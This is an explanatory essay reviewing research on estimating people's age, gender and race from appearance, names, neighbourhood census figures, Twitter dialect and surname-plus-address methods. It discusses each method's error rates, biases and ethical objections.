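Many refugee lawyers prefer an assessment by trained social workers, who consider a young person's history and behaviour as well as their appearance and follow standards set by the courts. *AI and Age Assessments*, by the UK law firm Irwin Mitchell, reports that many consider these assessments a safer alternative at present. They take time and skilled staff, and the result is still a judgement. While an assessment is under way, the local authority may house an adult as a child, and that adult may then share a home or a classroom with children.

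A wider safety margin has the same drawback. If a program with an average error of 3 years alone decided whether 500 people aged 17 and 500 aged 22 were adults, a threshold of 18 would send about 198 of the children to adult accommodation and 72 of the adults to children's services. A threshold of 25 would send only 8 children to adult accommodation, but 394 adults to children's services. At the border, social workers would have to assess those adults, whereas in an online age check they would show a passport.

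Appeals would correct some of the remaining mistakes if they were quick and the young person had a lawyer. The government would have to pay for quick appeals and lawyers, and decide where to house people while they waited. Treating them as children until the appeal ended would protect those who were children, but would also give adults a reason to appeal.

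## Gender and race guessed from scholars' names

Databases of scientific papers don't record authors' gender or race, so researchers use software to guess them from the authors' names. They use the guesses to study, for example, whether women publish less or whether journals reject more papers by Asian authors. Lockhart and colleagues tested this software by asking authors their gender and race, whereas most earlier tests compared its guesses with human guesses.

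### What 19,924 authors said about themselves

The researchers emailed a survey to 139,882 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 of them (14%) answered. They asked respondents for their gender, with "non-binary" among the options, and separately whether they were transgender. For race they used official US categories, which 91% of respondents accepted. They then ran the authors' published names through four tools that guess gender and four that guess race.

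Genderize.io, the most popular gender tool, mislabelled 4.6% of the people it classified. It misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men (about 7% of women and 2% of men, calculated from the published counts). Because it assigns only male or female, it mislabelled every non-binary scholar. Among Chinese scholars, it misgendered 43% of the women and 13% of the men. The other gender tools showed the same general pattern. Large differences between groups remained even among labels with at least 99% confidence.

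The tool misgendered 57% of transgender scholars, but 92% of those it misgendered were also non-binary. It mislabelled only 8% of trans men, whereas the face classifiers that Scheuerman's team tested in 2019 mislabelled about 30%. The survey included fewer than 100 trans people, so the 8% is rough. Still, the difference makes sense because many trans people choose a name that fits their gender.

The race tools did worse, with accuracy ranging from 47% to 86%, even though a label counted as correct if it matched any of the races a person had chosen. The best tool, predictrace, mislabelled fewer than 10% of white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars, but between 55% and 80% of scholars who were Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern or North African, or who described themselves as "Other". Overall accuracy hides these differences because the survey had about 13,500 white respondents and only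 536 Black ones. Mislabelling every Black scholar would have added less than three percentage points to the overall error rate.

Within racial groups, error rates also varied with parents' education. Black scholars whose parents had PhDs had a different error rate from those whose parents had not attended college, and among Indian scholars the difference was in the opposite direction. (The article is inconsistent about which group had which pattern.) No single correction for parental education would therefore work for everyone.

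### How the errors change a finding

If the tool made errors at the rates in the survey, it would label 57 of 100 Chinese women and 13 of 100 Chinese men as women. That is 70 of the 200 people, so the group would appear to be 35% female when it is actually 50% female.

Such errors can create a false trend. If a field stays half female while Chinese scholars grow from 10% to 40% of its authors, and the tool is right about everyone else, the measured share of women falls from 48.5% to 44%. Errors can also shrink a real difference. If the Chinese women's papers average 80 citations and the men's average 100, the averages are about 84 for scholars labelled women and 93 for those labelled men, which reduces the gap from 20 citations to about 9.

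A researcher who knew the error rates could correct the measured share. Let *s* be the measured share of women, *a* the fraction of women whom the tool labels men, and *b* the fraction of men whom it labels women. The true share is then (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*), which in this example is (0.35 − 0.13) / 0.44, or 50%. But the result depends heavily on the error rates. If the tool misgendered 35% of the women and 20% of the men in another field, a measured share of 35% would mean a true share of one third.

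Lockhart and colleagues expect the error rate for a group such as Chinese women to apply to other populations better than the overall rate does, but they say that finding the exact errors in a new dataset would require repeating the survey there. A rule of thumb such as "the tools undercount women" is also unreliable, because women made up 76% of the Chinese scholars whom Genderize.io misgendered but only 46% of the misgendered Japanese scholars.

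### Why more data doesn't solve the problem

For *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, Van Buskirk and colleagues combined 36 public sources covering more than 150 countries and 500,000 names. Their tool performed about as well as four paid services, and they concluded that all five were already close to the best accuracy possible from names alone, which suggests that a longer list of names would help little. In their worldwide data, assigning everyone with the same name its more common gender would be wrong for about 42% of people called Leslie and 33% of those called Kim.

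Some names lose information about gender when they are written in Latin letters. 张伟 is a man's name and 张薇 is a woman's, but English-language journals print both as Zhang Wei. A program that read the Chinese characters could tell them apart, but the databases contain only the Latin letters. In one test set, 47% of authors with Chinese names had a first name that was missing from the combined sources or only weakly linked to a gender, compared with 5% of authors with English names.

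The gender associated with a name can also vary by country and decade. Jean, for example, is usually a man's name in France and a woman's name in the United States. Van Buskirk and colleagues tested whether accounting for country improves accuracy by guessing each author's country from the full name and then using only that country's records. Accuracy did not consistently improve, partly because the extra step changed only 12% of the labels for such names.

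Even a complete list of names describes a different population from the one under study. Suppose 77% of Leslies in the general population are women, and a researcher is studying a field where only 20% of people are women. If Leslies are as likely to enter the field as other people of their gender, only about 46% of the Leslies in it will be women. The best guess for a Leslie in that field is therefore a man, even though the list is correct.

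Large language models have raised accuracy for race. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, reports up to 84.7% accuracy on racially balanced samples of US voters, compared with 68.2% for BISG, which combines surname and address. But Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, found that part of the models' advantage comes from leaving some people unlabelled. Claude Haiku, one of the three models they tested, labelled only half of their sample of 19,998 North Carolina voters. An older tool did better when they counted only the half of its labels with the highest confidence. Haiku's labelling rate also varied with voters' age, which inflated an age gap by six years.

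### Cut-offs and probabilities

Many researchers keep only the names that point strongly to one group. In *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, Kozlowski and colleagues tested how this affects estimates of race, using 1.6 million US scientists who were first authors. The table shows how people with each of three surnames described themselves in the 2010 US census, and what happens to each name under a 90% cut-off.

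| Surname | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | With a 90% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | 0.6% | 0.5% | 94.1% | 4.8% | Everyone is Hispanic |
| Washington | 0.3% | 91.6% | 2.7% | 5.4% | Everyone is Black |
| Lee | 43.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% | 37.3% | Everyone is left out |

The surname Washington is unusual, because Black and white Americans share most surnames. Slaveholders imposed names on the people they enslaved, and some families kept those names in the hope that relatives who had been sold away could find them. Few surnames are therefore distinctive enough to identify someone as Black, while many are common almost only among white people. Suppose a group has 900 white and 100 Black authors. If half of the white authors but only a fifth of the Black authors have a surname that passes the cut-off, the researcher keeps 450 white and 20 Black authors, so the Black share falls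 from 10% to about 4%.

With a 90% probability cut-off, every version of the method that Kozlowski and colleagues tried severely undercounted Black authors, and most overcounted white ones. They recommend adding up the probabilities for each race instead, so that each author named Lee counts as 0.44 of an Asian author, 0.37 of a white author and 0.17 of a Black author. This keeps everyone in the count, including Black authors whom a cut-off discards because people of other races share their surnames.

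Kozlowski and colleagues treated the sum of the probabilities as the closest available thing to the truth, but their probabilities describe the whole US population, not scientists. By their estimate, Asian people make up 24.5% of the authors and only 5% of the population. Adjusting for the authors' racial make-up, as in the Leslie example, raises the probability that an author called Lee is Asian from 44% to about 83%. The sum is therefore only a rough estimate of the true shares among scientists. The bias from cut-offs is better established, because Kozlowski and colleagues also found that bias in the census list itself, where the true shares are known.

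Surnames missing from the list affected about 19% of the articles and probably belong disproportionately to Asian migrants, so leaving them out undercounts Asian authors. Using sums also doesn't fix the errors in a study that relates race to another trait. Lockhart and colleagues object that the correction for Black authors assumes the same error rate for all of them, which would distort an analysis of parents' education.

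### The case against guessing identity from names

Gautam and colleagues want researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling human language, to stop inferring anyone's identity from a name. One of the four authors is Os Keyes, who wrote the 2018 review of face classification papers, and three of the four are trans.

They argue that a name is mainly evidence about the people who gave it. They recommend using names to study groups of name-givers, such as a social class or a generation of parents, as the sociologist Sasha Weitman advised in 1981. A rise in babies called Madeleine shows something about parents' tastes, but not how any particular Madeleine will later identify. People who rename themselves may also be trying to avoid being categorized. In one survey the paper cites, half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their name chose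 a gender-neutral one.

Their other main argument is that researchers have no neutral way to treat an ambiguous name, since giving everyone with that name the likelier label and leaving the name out both distort the results.

The labels can also outlast the study. In 2012, two researchers published a list of authors in natural language processing with a binary gender beside each name, and others have kept using it. According to Gautam and colleagues, the list misgenders some scientists and preserves names that trans scientists no longer use. The two researchers needed only totals for their study, so they could have avoided much of this harm by keeping the list private.

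Gautam and colleagues accept studies of what a language model associates with a name, such as whether it links Marius with the pronoun "he". They consider experiments with imaginary people marginally acceptable, because these don't misgender anyone, though they do reinforce stereotypes about names. They reject any result about real people, such as a count of women in a field, that relies on names alone rather than on the gender those people have stated.

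Their argument is strong against labelling individuals, but it doesn't show that every total is badly wrong. Van Buskirk and colleagues ran their tool on the same 2012 list and estimated that 73.2% of the authors were men, compared with 72.7% according to the list's mostly hand-assigned labels. The tool mislabelled some men and some women, but these errors nearly cancelled out in the total. They would not cancel in the Chinese example, and a researcher can't tell whether they will without checking a sample. The comparison with the list is also weak evidence, because the list's compilers relied partly on names and photographs and didn't ask most of the authors their gender.

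### Studies of how readers react to names

One reply is that studies of discrimination, such as in CV screening, often need data on how people are perceived. Lockhart and colleagues approve of a study that compared how journals treated papers by authors with East Asian names and those with British-origin names. If a Chinese scholar publishes under an English husband's surname, an editor may take her for British, so her own description of her ethnicity would be the wrong data for measuring the editor's bias. Gautam and colleagues also accept research on perceptions, provided researchers don't assume everyone reads names the same way.

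This reply defends the use of names, but not every label a tool produces. Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026), in *The Legibility Gap*, asked 750 people in the United States to choose scholars for a real Facebook campaign. Some participants then learned what percentage of their picks were women, and everyone chose one more scholar. The feedback raised the share who picked a Western woman from 10.8% to 21.1%. The share who picked a woman from an Eastern country rose only from 8.2% to 10.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

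Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with participants in China, South Korea, Italy and Germany. Among the Chinese and South Korean participants, the feedback raised the rate at which they chose Western women from 7.8% to 17.7%, but the rate for Eastern women rose only from 8.1% to 9.0%. Unfamiliarity with Asian names can't easily explain the difference. They conclude that these names no longer indicate gender once they are written in English.

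Many readers who see "Zhang Wei" may perceive no particular gender. A tool that labels the name "male" would record a perception that those readers didn't have. A study of reactions to names therefore needs to include a category for names without a clear gender, or to ask a sample of readers what gender they perceive.

The same weakness can affect who benefits from efforts to help women. Some scientists now run their reference lists through a gender tool and publish the result to encourage others to cite women. Wang and colleagues compared 216 papers that did this with 432 similar papers that did not. Women's names made up 30.8% of the citations in the first group and 23.8% in the second. The share of men's names hardly differed, but names without a clear gender were 8.6 percentage points less common in the first group, and Chinese names were also less common. The tool could not identify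 which of the unclear names belonged to women, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that Chinese women lost citations. Authors who publish such statements may also differ from other authors in what they cite.

### A census of computer scientists

Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, used names with more safeguards than most studies. They studied how well connected 5,670 computer science faculty at 178 US universities were through co-authored papers. They used a tool to guess gender from first names and accepted its guess if it was at least 75% confident, or 85% for names that seemed East Asian. For everyone else, student assistants judged gender from photographs. They assigned race in a similar way.

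They also surveyed the faculty and received 820 replies. Their labels matched the self-reported gender of 794 out of 811 people (98%) and the self-reported race of 733 out of 797 (92%). The gender figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same replies to choose their cut-offs. For race, they tested the method on replies they had held back and still got 92%, although it often misclassified Black and Middle Eastern scholars as white.

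Of the 17 scholars whose gender was wrong, 15 were non-binary, and these were all the non-binary scholars who had replied. The assistants had put three of them in the category "non-binary/uncertain", but the procedure used the name first and never used the assistants' answer. The finished dataset lists at most 13 of its 5,670 people as non-binary, fewer than the 15 who said they were non-binary among the 811 who stated their gender.

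Barnes and colleagues, citing Gautam and colleagues, caution that their labels reflect "sociological formations" and not the identity of particular people. But the advice they cite is about the people who give names, while their own findings, such as that women and racial minorities are less central in the network, are about the people who have those names. The survey is a better defence because it shows that the labels are usually right for women and men in this population. They also published their data without names, which avoids the harm of the 2012 list.

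The researchers then simulated a fellowship that would pair scholars from racial minorities at lower-ranked universities with collaborators at top departments. Inferred race is adequate for estimating how much such a fellowship might help, but a real one would have to choose individuals, and it could ask applicants their race.

### Lockhart's five principles

Lockhart and colleagues recommend five principles for using names. One is to match the method to the cause under study, so that names are used to study the effects of how other people classify someone rather than the effects of identity. Another is to build the tool for the population in question. They cite a study of Indramayu, a district in Indonesia, where parents' choice of a Javanese, Indonesian or Arabic name is a strong sign of how religious they are, though a tool based on this would be useless in most other places.

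They also advise using names only for groups that the tools classify accurately. Many recent studies do this by excluding people. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026) covers only US authors classed as white or Hispanic, and *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) excludes authors with the 60 most common Chinese and Korean surnames. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) varies its cut-offs by country and period to reach at least 90% accuracy, and assigns both a gender and a country to 1.26 million of its 2.43 million authors. The results are more reliable for the people who remain, but a study that excludes most Chinese and Korean authors can't support a general conclusion about women in science.

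A further principle is to report only totals and to check them against a survey of the same population, because a total can hide large errors that cancel out. Breaking the totals down by other traits is risky because error rates vary with traits such as disability. Even among cisgender scholars, Genderize.io misgendered disabled people 60% more often than others, so researchers relating gender to disability could mistake the tool's errors for a real pattern.

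The remaining principle is to refuse to guess. Researchers rarely guess people's sexuality, disability or class from their names, although the information would often be useful, and Lockhart and colleagues think gender and race often deserve the same restraint. Given their results, a study of non-binary scholars would need to ask people directly instead of guessing, because the gender tools always mislabel non-binary people. A study of how Black scholars' careers depend on their parents' education would also need to ask, because the best race tool fails to identify most Black scholars and its errors vary with that education.

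## Neighbourhood census figures attached to tweets and street images

Researchers who study Twitter often cannot use names to estimate race, because many users give obviously made-up names. But some tweets include the coordinates they were sent from, and the US census publishes the racial make-up of every neighbourhood. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, combined these two sources to study African-American English without labelling any author by name or photograph.

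African-American English has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. Its speakers may say "he be driving" to mean that he drives regularly, or leave out the "is" in "he is at home". Millions of Americans speak it, including some who are not Black, but not all Black Americans do. Earlier researchers had found the dialect on Twitter by searching for particular words, which mostly turns up the people who use those words. Blodgett and colleagues wanted a broader sample to test whether language software works as well on the dialect as on other English.

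### Four percentages for each user

They started with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013, of which 90 million had coordinates inside a US census block group. To focus on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and tweets from users with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

Blodgett and colleagues then gave each tweet the percentages of the block group's residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They averaged these figures over all of a user's tweets. A user who sent six tweets from a block group that was 80% Black and four from one that was 30% Black would get a figure of 60% Black. They wrote that reading this figure as the probability that the user is Black requires "strong assumptions", and preferred to call it "a rough proxy" for the likely demographics of the author and the neighbourhood.

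The simplest next step is to average the census figures of everyone who uses a given word. This shows which words are typical of Black neighbourhoods, but it doesn't distinguish between tweets by the same user, and many people switch dialects depending on whom they are talking to. The researchers therefore built a statistical model that scores each tweet separately.

### How the model ties words to groups

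For each of the four census groups, the model has a list of how often each of 191,873 words appears in the language associated with that group. It treats every word in a tweet as coming from one of the four lists. It also assumes that a user usually draws on the lists in proportions close to the groups' shares of the population in the places they tweet from, though the proportions can vary from tweet to tweet.

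The lists are unknown at the start. The program finds them by going through all 586 million words in the tweets again and again, each time reassigning every word to a list at random. Leaving out a small adjustment for rare words, the probability of choosing a particular list is proportional to

(frequency of the word on that list) × (*n* + 10*p*)

where *n* is the number of other words in the tweet that currently belong to the list, and *p* is the group's share of the user's neighbourhood figures.

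Suppose a user's figures are 30% Black and 70% white, and a tweet has ten words. Of the first nine, six are currently on the African-American list and three on the white list. The second factor is then 6 + 3 = 9 for the African-American list and 3 + 7 = 10 for the white list. If the tenth word is equally frequent on both lists, it has a 47% chance of being assigned to the African-American list. If it is ten times as frequent on that list, the chance rises to 90%, even though the user mostly tweets from white areas. Over many passes, words that appear mainly in Black neighbourhoods and alongside other such words end up on the same list. The researchers ran 300 passes and averaged the last 50.

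The 10 in the formula works like ten extra words added to each tweet, divided according to the neighbourhood's census figures. Tweets in the samples averaged about nine words, so the census figures count for roughly as much as the tweet's own words. A larger number would tie the results more tightly to the census. Blodgett and colleagues admit that there was no obviously right value to choose, because race and dialect are only loosely connected.

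An early version with only two groups, Black and everyone else, put Spanish words on the African-American list. The four-group version put them on the Asian list, along with words from other foreign languages. Users' scores for that list correlated at only 0.29 with the Asian share of their neighbourhoods, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three groups. The "Asian" list was therefore largely a catch-all, and the researchers didn't use it to study Asian Americans.

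The final corpus includes only users with at least 80% of their words on the African-American list and less than 5% on the Hispanic and Asian lists combined. These users had written 830,000 tweets, and a matching set of "white-aligned" tweets contained 7.3 million. Together the two sets make up about 14% of the tweets, so most of the material was too mixed for either.

### Checking the corpus against known features of the dialect

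Blodgett and colleagues checked their results against 31 spellings that linguists already knew to reflect African-American pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't". All but one were more typical of the African-American list than of the others, and 13 were at least 100 times as frequent there. The exception was "brotha", which seems to have passed into general use.

They also searched for three grammatical constructions. Phrases such as "I be tripping" were about 12 times as common in the African-American-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. The future "gon", as in "she gon be single", was 14 times as common, and "done" for a completed action, as in "I done laughed", was nine times as common.

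This is good evidence that the corpus contains the dialect, but not evidence of the tweeters' race, which the researchers never checked.

### English that software took for Danish

Someone who wants to measure public opinion from tweets will often begin by discarding everything that isn't in English, using a program that identifies languages. One popular program, langid.py, was more than 99.9% confident that the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" was in Danish. ("Den" is "then", and "finna" means "about to".)

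In the 2016 study, langid.py classified 13.2% of the African-American-aligned tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. The researchers read 300 of the tweets that langid.py or Twitter's own program had labelled non-English, and only three were clearly in another language. Short tweets are harder to identify, so a difference in length between the two sets could have caused part of the gap. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), Blodgett and O'Connor therefore ran four programs on 20,000 tweets and compared the results for tweets of similar length. The table shows the share that each program correctly identified as English, with the African-American-aligned figure first.

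| Program | Up to 5 words | 6 to 10 words | 11 to 15 words | Over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% / 70.8% | 84.6% / 91.6% | 93.0% / 98.0% | 96.2% / 99.8% |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% / 77.9% | 91.9% / 95.7% | 96.4% / 99.0% | 98.0% / 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% / 94.2% | 98.5% / 99.6% | 99.6% / 99.9% | 99.5% / 99.9% |
| Twitter | 54.0% / 73.7% | 87.5% / 91.5% | 95.7% / 96.0% | 98.5% / 95.1% |

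The programs did worse on the African-American-aligned tweets in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Most of the gaps are a few percentage points, but the shortest tweets matter a great deal because they make up 41.7% of the African-American-aligned messages. An analyst who relied on Twitter's labels would keep 54.0% of those short tweets and 73.7% of the white-aligned ones. This would undercount opinions in the short African-American-aligned tweets by 27% relative to those in the white-aligned ones.

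These results are for 2017 software (2013 for Twitter's labels), but they show a good use of neighbourhood figures. A program that mistakes this English for Danish does so whoever wrote the tweet, so the finding doesn't depend on any author's race. The results don't show that the programs discard 27% of Black users' short tweets, since many Black users don't write this way.

Blodgett and colleagues also used the model to overrule langid.py when it classified a tweet as not English but at least 90% of the tweet's language matched the African-American, Hispanic and white lists combined. On new tweets from 2014, this raised the share of strongly African-American-aligned tweets recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5%.

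### Police cars in dashcam images

Neighbourhood figures can also replace demographic recognition in studies of photographs. US police forces rarely publish where they send patrols, although patrols affect other statistics. If officers spend more time in one area, they will make more arrests there for the same amount of crime, and software trained on arrest records may then rate the area as more dangerous. In *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) looked for police vehicles in 24.8 million dashcam pictures from New York taxi and ride-share drivers.

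The researchers trained a program to recognise police vehicles and tested it on 20,000 randomly chosen images. Given one image with a police vehicle and one without, it would score the one with the vehicle higher about 99% of the time. The program found police vehicles in 233,596 images, just under 1% of the total, and never classified a face. The researchers also tried to detect officers on foot, but gave up because the people labelling the training pictures kept confusing officers with construction workers and cyclists in reflective vests.

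The program could create a false disparity if it made more errors in some areas than in others, so Franchi and colleagues compared its accuracy in areas with high and low shares of each racial group. They found it about equally accurate in all of them.

They then combined the pictures with the census. For each racial group, they calculated how often a member of the group would see a police vehicle on a street in their home block group:

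police exposure of group *g* = sum over all areas of (share of *g* living in the area) × (share of the area's images with a police vehicle)

For example, a city might have two areas of 1,000 people each. In the first, 800 residents are Black and 200 are white, and police vehicles appear in 2% of the images. In the second, 200 are Black and 800 are white, and police vehicles appear in 1% of the images. Black residents' exposure is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 1% = 1.8%, and white residents' is 1.2%. This weighting also stops areas where drivers took more pictures from dominating the result.

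In residential zones, Black and Hispanic New Yorkers lived with 1.08 times the city's average police presence, compared with 0.95 times for white residents and 0.81 times for Asian residents. People in the poorest quarter of areas lived with 1.19 times the average, and those in the richest quarter with 0.91 times. Commercial zones had almost twice the average, which is why some of the wealthiest parts of Manhattan were also among the most heavily policed. The highest level was in Gramercy, which has a large police training centre.

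Franchi and colleagues chose not to adjust for crime or population density. They argue that unequal exposure matters whatever its cause, since it can distort arrest data. That seems right, but it means the study can't show that the police send more cars to an area because of its residents' race. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing this in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*. They followed the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities and found that police spent 0.27% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents. A disparity remained after they controlled for density, socioeconomic conditions and crime. Phones also record officers on foot, whom the dashcam study missed.

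The main results also cover only October and November 2020, during the pandemic, and drivers may have avoided streets with protests, where there would have been many police. The people in the pictures had not agreed to take part. The researchers judged that the public benefit outweighed the lack of consent, which is easier to accept because they recorded nothing about anyone's identity.

### The ecological fallacy

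The dashcam study and the tweet study both use block groups. The census directly records who lives in each one, which is the information the dashcam study requires. The tweet study requires information about who posts from there, which the census doesn't record.

Suppose an area has 1,000 residents, 700 of them Black. If 10% of the Black residents and 50% of the others post on Twitter, the posters are 70 Black people and 150 others. Only 32% of the posters are Black, but a researcher using the census would attach a figure of 70% to each poster's tweets. This is an ecological fallacy, because the area's average is wrong for the people under study. Collecting more tweets from the area would not help, since they would come from the same unrepresentative group.

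Black Americans were over-represented on Twitter, so in many areas the error probably ran the other way. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018), in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, list this among the biases of census-matched tweets. They also point out that census figures go out of date, that users who share their location differ from those who don't, and that people may tweet away from home. For example, a student who sends three tweets from home, in a block group that is 80% Black, and seven from a campus that is 10% Black gets an average of 31%.

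In mixed areas, the figures do little to distinguish one user from another. If a block group is half Black and half white, every user who tweets only from there gets the same 50%, and the model can separate them only by their words. The final corpus therefore favours people who tweet from segregated neighbourhoods and use the dialect heavily. A Black lawyer who lives in a white suburb and writes standard English would probably end up among the white-aligned users.

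The dashcam study has a milder version of this problem because it assumes that everyone in a block group is equally likely to see a police car. If the cars mostly pass the streets where the area's Black residents live, the real disparity is larger than the measured one. Block groups are small enough that this is unlikely to overturn the result.

The fallacy is easy to commit when the area results look strong. *Uncovering the Associations between Human Big Five Personality Traits and Built Environment* (Ito, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared personality tests with street images in four Texas cities. Street features and socioeconomic conditions accounted for 47% of the variation between ZIP code areas in average openness to experience. A picture of someone's street can't be assumed to predict their own personality that well, because averaging removes most of the differences between neighbours,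 and those differences account for much of the variation between people.

Area figures are well suited to questions about how institutions treat places, because researchers don't need to know the race of any particular passer-by to answer them. Franchi and colleagues suggest using dashcams to see whether a city responds more slowly to hazards in some neighbourhoods. Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, had already used street images to estimate the number of surveillance cameras and examine the racial composition of the areas where they were concentrated.

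Neighbourhood census figures are a poor guide to how an institution treats different people in the same place. The dashcam results can't show whether officers on one street stop Black drivers more often than white drivers, because everyone on the street is assigned the same area figure. A tweet's block group also can't show whether Black users disagree with their white neighbours about a candidate.

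### When later researchers treated dialect as race

Blodgett and O'Connor hesitated to call their two sets "African-American English" and "Standard American English" because the sets only reflect language that correlates with where people live. Some later users of the corpus were less careful. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large collection of tests, uses the corpus to compare how well models predict the two kinds of tweet. It describes the 80% cut-off as the probability that the poster belongs to the demographic group, when the cut-off actually refers to the language. *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022) calls the scores a "race attribute" and concludes that they are accurate because residence is closely associated with race.

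In *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, Field and Waseem (2021) reviewed 79 papers on language technology that mention race and found that most also treated race as a single fixed variable with a correct label.

Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar tested how well models trained on the corpus predict race by surveying Twitter users, 374 of whom described themselves as African-American. They trained one model on the language of users in the corpus and another on its individual messages. They measured how often each model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member, where guessing would give 0.5. The user model averaged 0.97 across the groups when checked against the corpus's own labels. When checked against self-reported race, it reached 0.73 for African-Americans and 0.56 for Asian users, while the message model reached 0.80 and 0.61.

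A model trained on the survey answers scored 0.87 for African-Americans, although it had fewer than 4,000 users to learn from, compared with 26,000 in the corpus. Its training and test users came from the same survey, which gave it an advantage. Still, the drop from 0.97 shows how misleading it is to test a model against labels derived from neighbourhoods and wording. The corpus contains some information about race, but far too little to classify individuals. *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users*, a review written for health researchers, says that future research should establish how accurate such methods are.

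The 2016 model can fail outside Twitter even when it is used only to detect dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used it to look for African-American English in web text for training language models. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics read a sample of the texts it found in C4, one large collection. They saw features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the model scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it scored 0.9 or higher. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The model had learned which words were associated with Black neighbourhoods on Twitter in 2013, and those words can include rappers' names, which are not dialect.

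This affects another finding by Deas and colleagues. They tested 16 filters that developers use to clean training text, and 13 were more likely to remove African-American-aligned web pages than white-aligned ones. They had selected pages that the same model scored at 0.8 or higher. If the high-scoring pages resembled those in C4, most contained no dialect, and some were lists of search terms, which a good filter should remove.

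The corpus also misses some speakers of the dialect. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) acknowledges that a classifier trained on the corpus may not recognise regional and social varieties whose speakers rarely use Twitter. Some people online also imitate the dialect without speaking it. The native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they saw the dialect's features were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and some came from companies' social media accounts.

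Researchers interested in African American English can use recordings of known speakers. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, took part of their material from transcribed interviews with Black Americans. They asked Black American annotators whether a text contained features of the dialect and whether it sounded like something a Black American would say. Asking these questions separately avoids equating dialect with race.

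### Accounts matched to voter records

Researchers who need to know who individual users are can match them to official records instead of classifying their posts. Smith, Gilsbach and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.2 million Twitter accounts matched to US voter records in *Longitudinal Relational Publics and their Discursive Overlap with Issue Publics*. They started with some 400 million accounts and 300 million voter records. An account matched a record if the first name, last name and city or state agreed, provided that no other account with the same name lacked a listed location.

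They used the matches to study the audiences of 150 clusters of popular accounts, on subjects from national politics to golf turf. Clusters on nonpolitical subjects had the most politically mixed audiences. Area figures could not have established this, because if everyone who follows a knitting account lives in a district that is half Republican, the audience will look evenly divided even if every follower is a Democrat.

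Smith and colleagues used only the names and locations that people had written in their profiles. This respects the choice of those who prefer to stay anonymous, but leaves them out of the study, along with anyone whose online name differs from the one on the voter roll. People who aren't registered to vote are missing too. Earlier work found that accounts matched in this way resemble US Twitter users as a whole, but Smith and colleagues warn that many marginalised groups are absent or badly under-represented. Some people in these groups may hide their names because they expect abuse, so a study of online abuse based on matched accounts could miss many of the people targeted.

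The records also use official categories, which may include only "male" and "female". Smith and colleagues acknowledge that careless use of such categories can do harm, and say they use them only where they have a theoretical reason. Their main analysis uses age, sex and party, but not race.

Matching is also more intrusive than attaching an area's average to a tweet, because it connects a named voter with everything the account has posted, without the account holder's consent. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar avoided this by paying people $3 to state their race and give their Twitter username. This gave them about 4,000 users instead of 1.2 million.

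## Surname and address as a stand-in for race in US lending

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates a person's race by combining their surname with census figures on the racial makeup of the area where they live. Including surnames means that estimates can differ between neighbours, which area figures alone would not allow. Marc Elliott and colleagues proposed BISG in 2009 for research on racial disparities in health care, and tested it on health plan members who had reported their race. US regulators then used it to look for discrimination in car loans, which led to a long dispute over whether estimated race could support a legal case.

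### How BISG works

The US Census Bureau has published a list of 151,671 surnames, each belonging to at least 100 people, with the share of those people in each of six racial and ethnic groups. In the 2000 census, 73% of people called Smith were white and 22% were Black, so a Smith starts with a 22% probability of being Black. BISG then adjusts this probability for the person's address:

probability of group *r* = (share of people with the surname who are in *r*) × (share of *r* living in the area) ÷ (the same product, added up over all groups)

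Suppose a person has a surname whose holders are 60% white, 30% Black and 10% from other groups. Suppose also that the share of all Black Americans who live in the person's census tract is eight times the share of all white Americans who live there, and that the share for the other groups is twice the white share.

| Group | Probability from surname | Relative share living in the tract | Product | Probability from both |
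|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1 | 60 | 19% |
| Black | 30% | 8 | 240 | 75% |
| Other | 10% | 2 | 20 | 6% |

The address raises the probability of being Black from 30% to 75%.

The 8 in the table compares the share of all Black Americans who live in the tract with the share of all white Americans who do. It is not the ratio of Black to white residents. Going by the 2010 census, a tract with about 790 white, 1,100 Black and 500 other adults would fit these ratios, and it is only 46% Black. The estimate is higher than 46% because it also uses the surname, and 30% of the people who have that surname are Black, compared with 12% of US adults.

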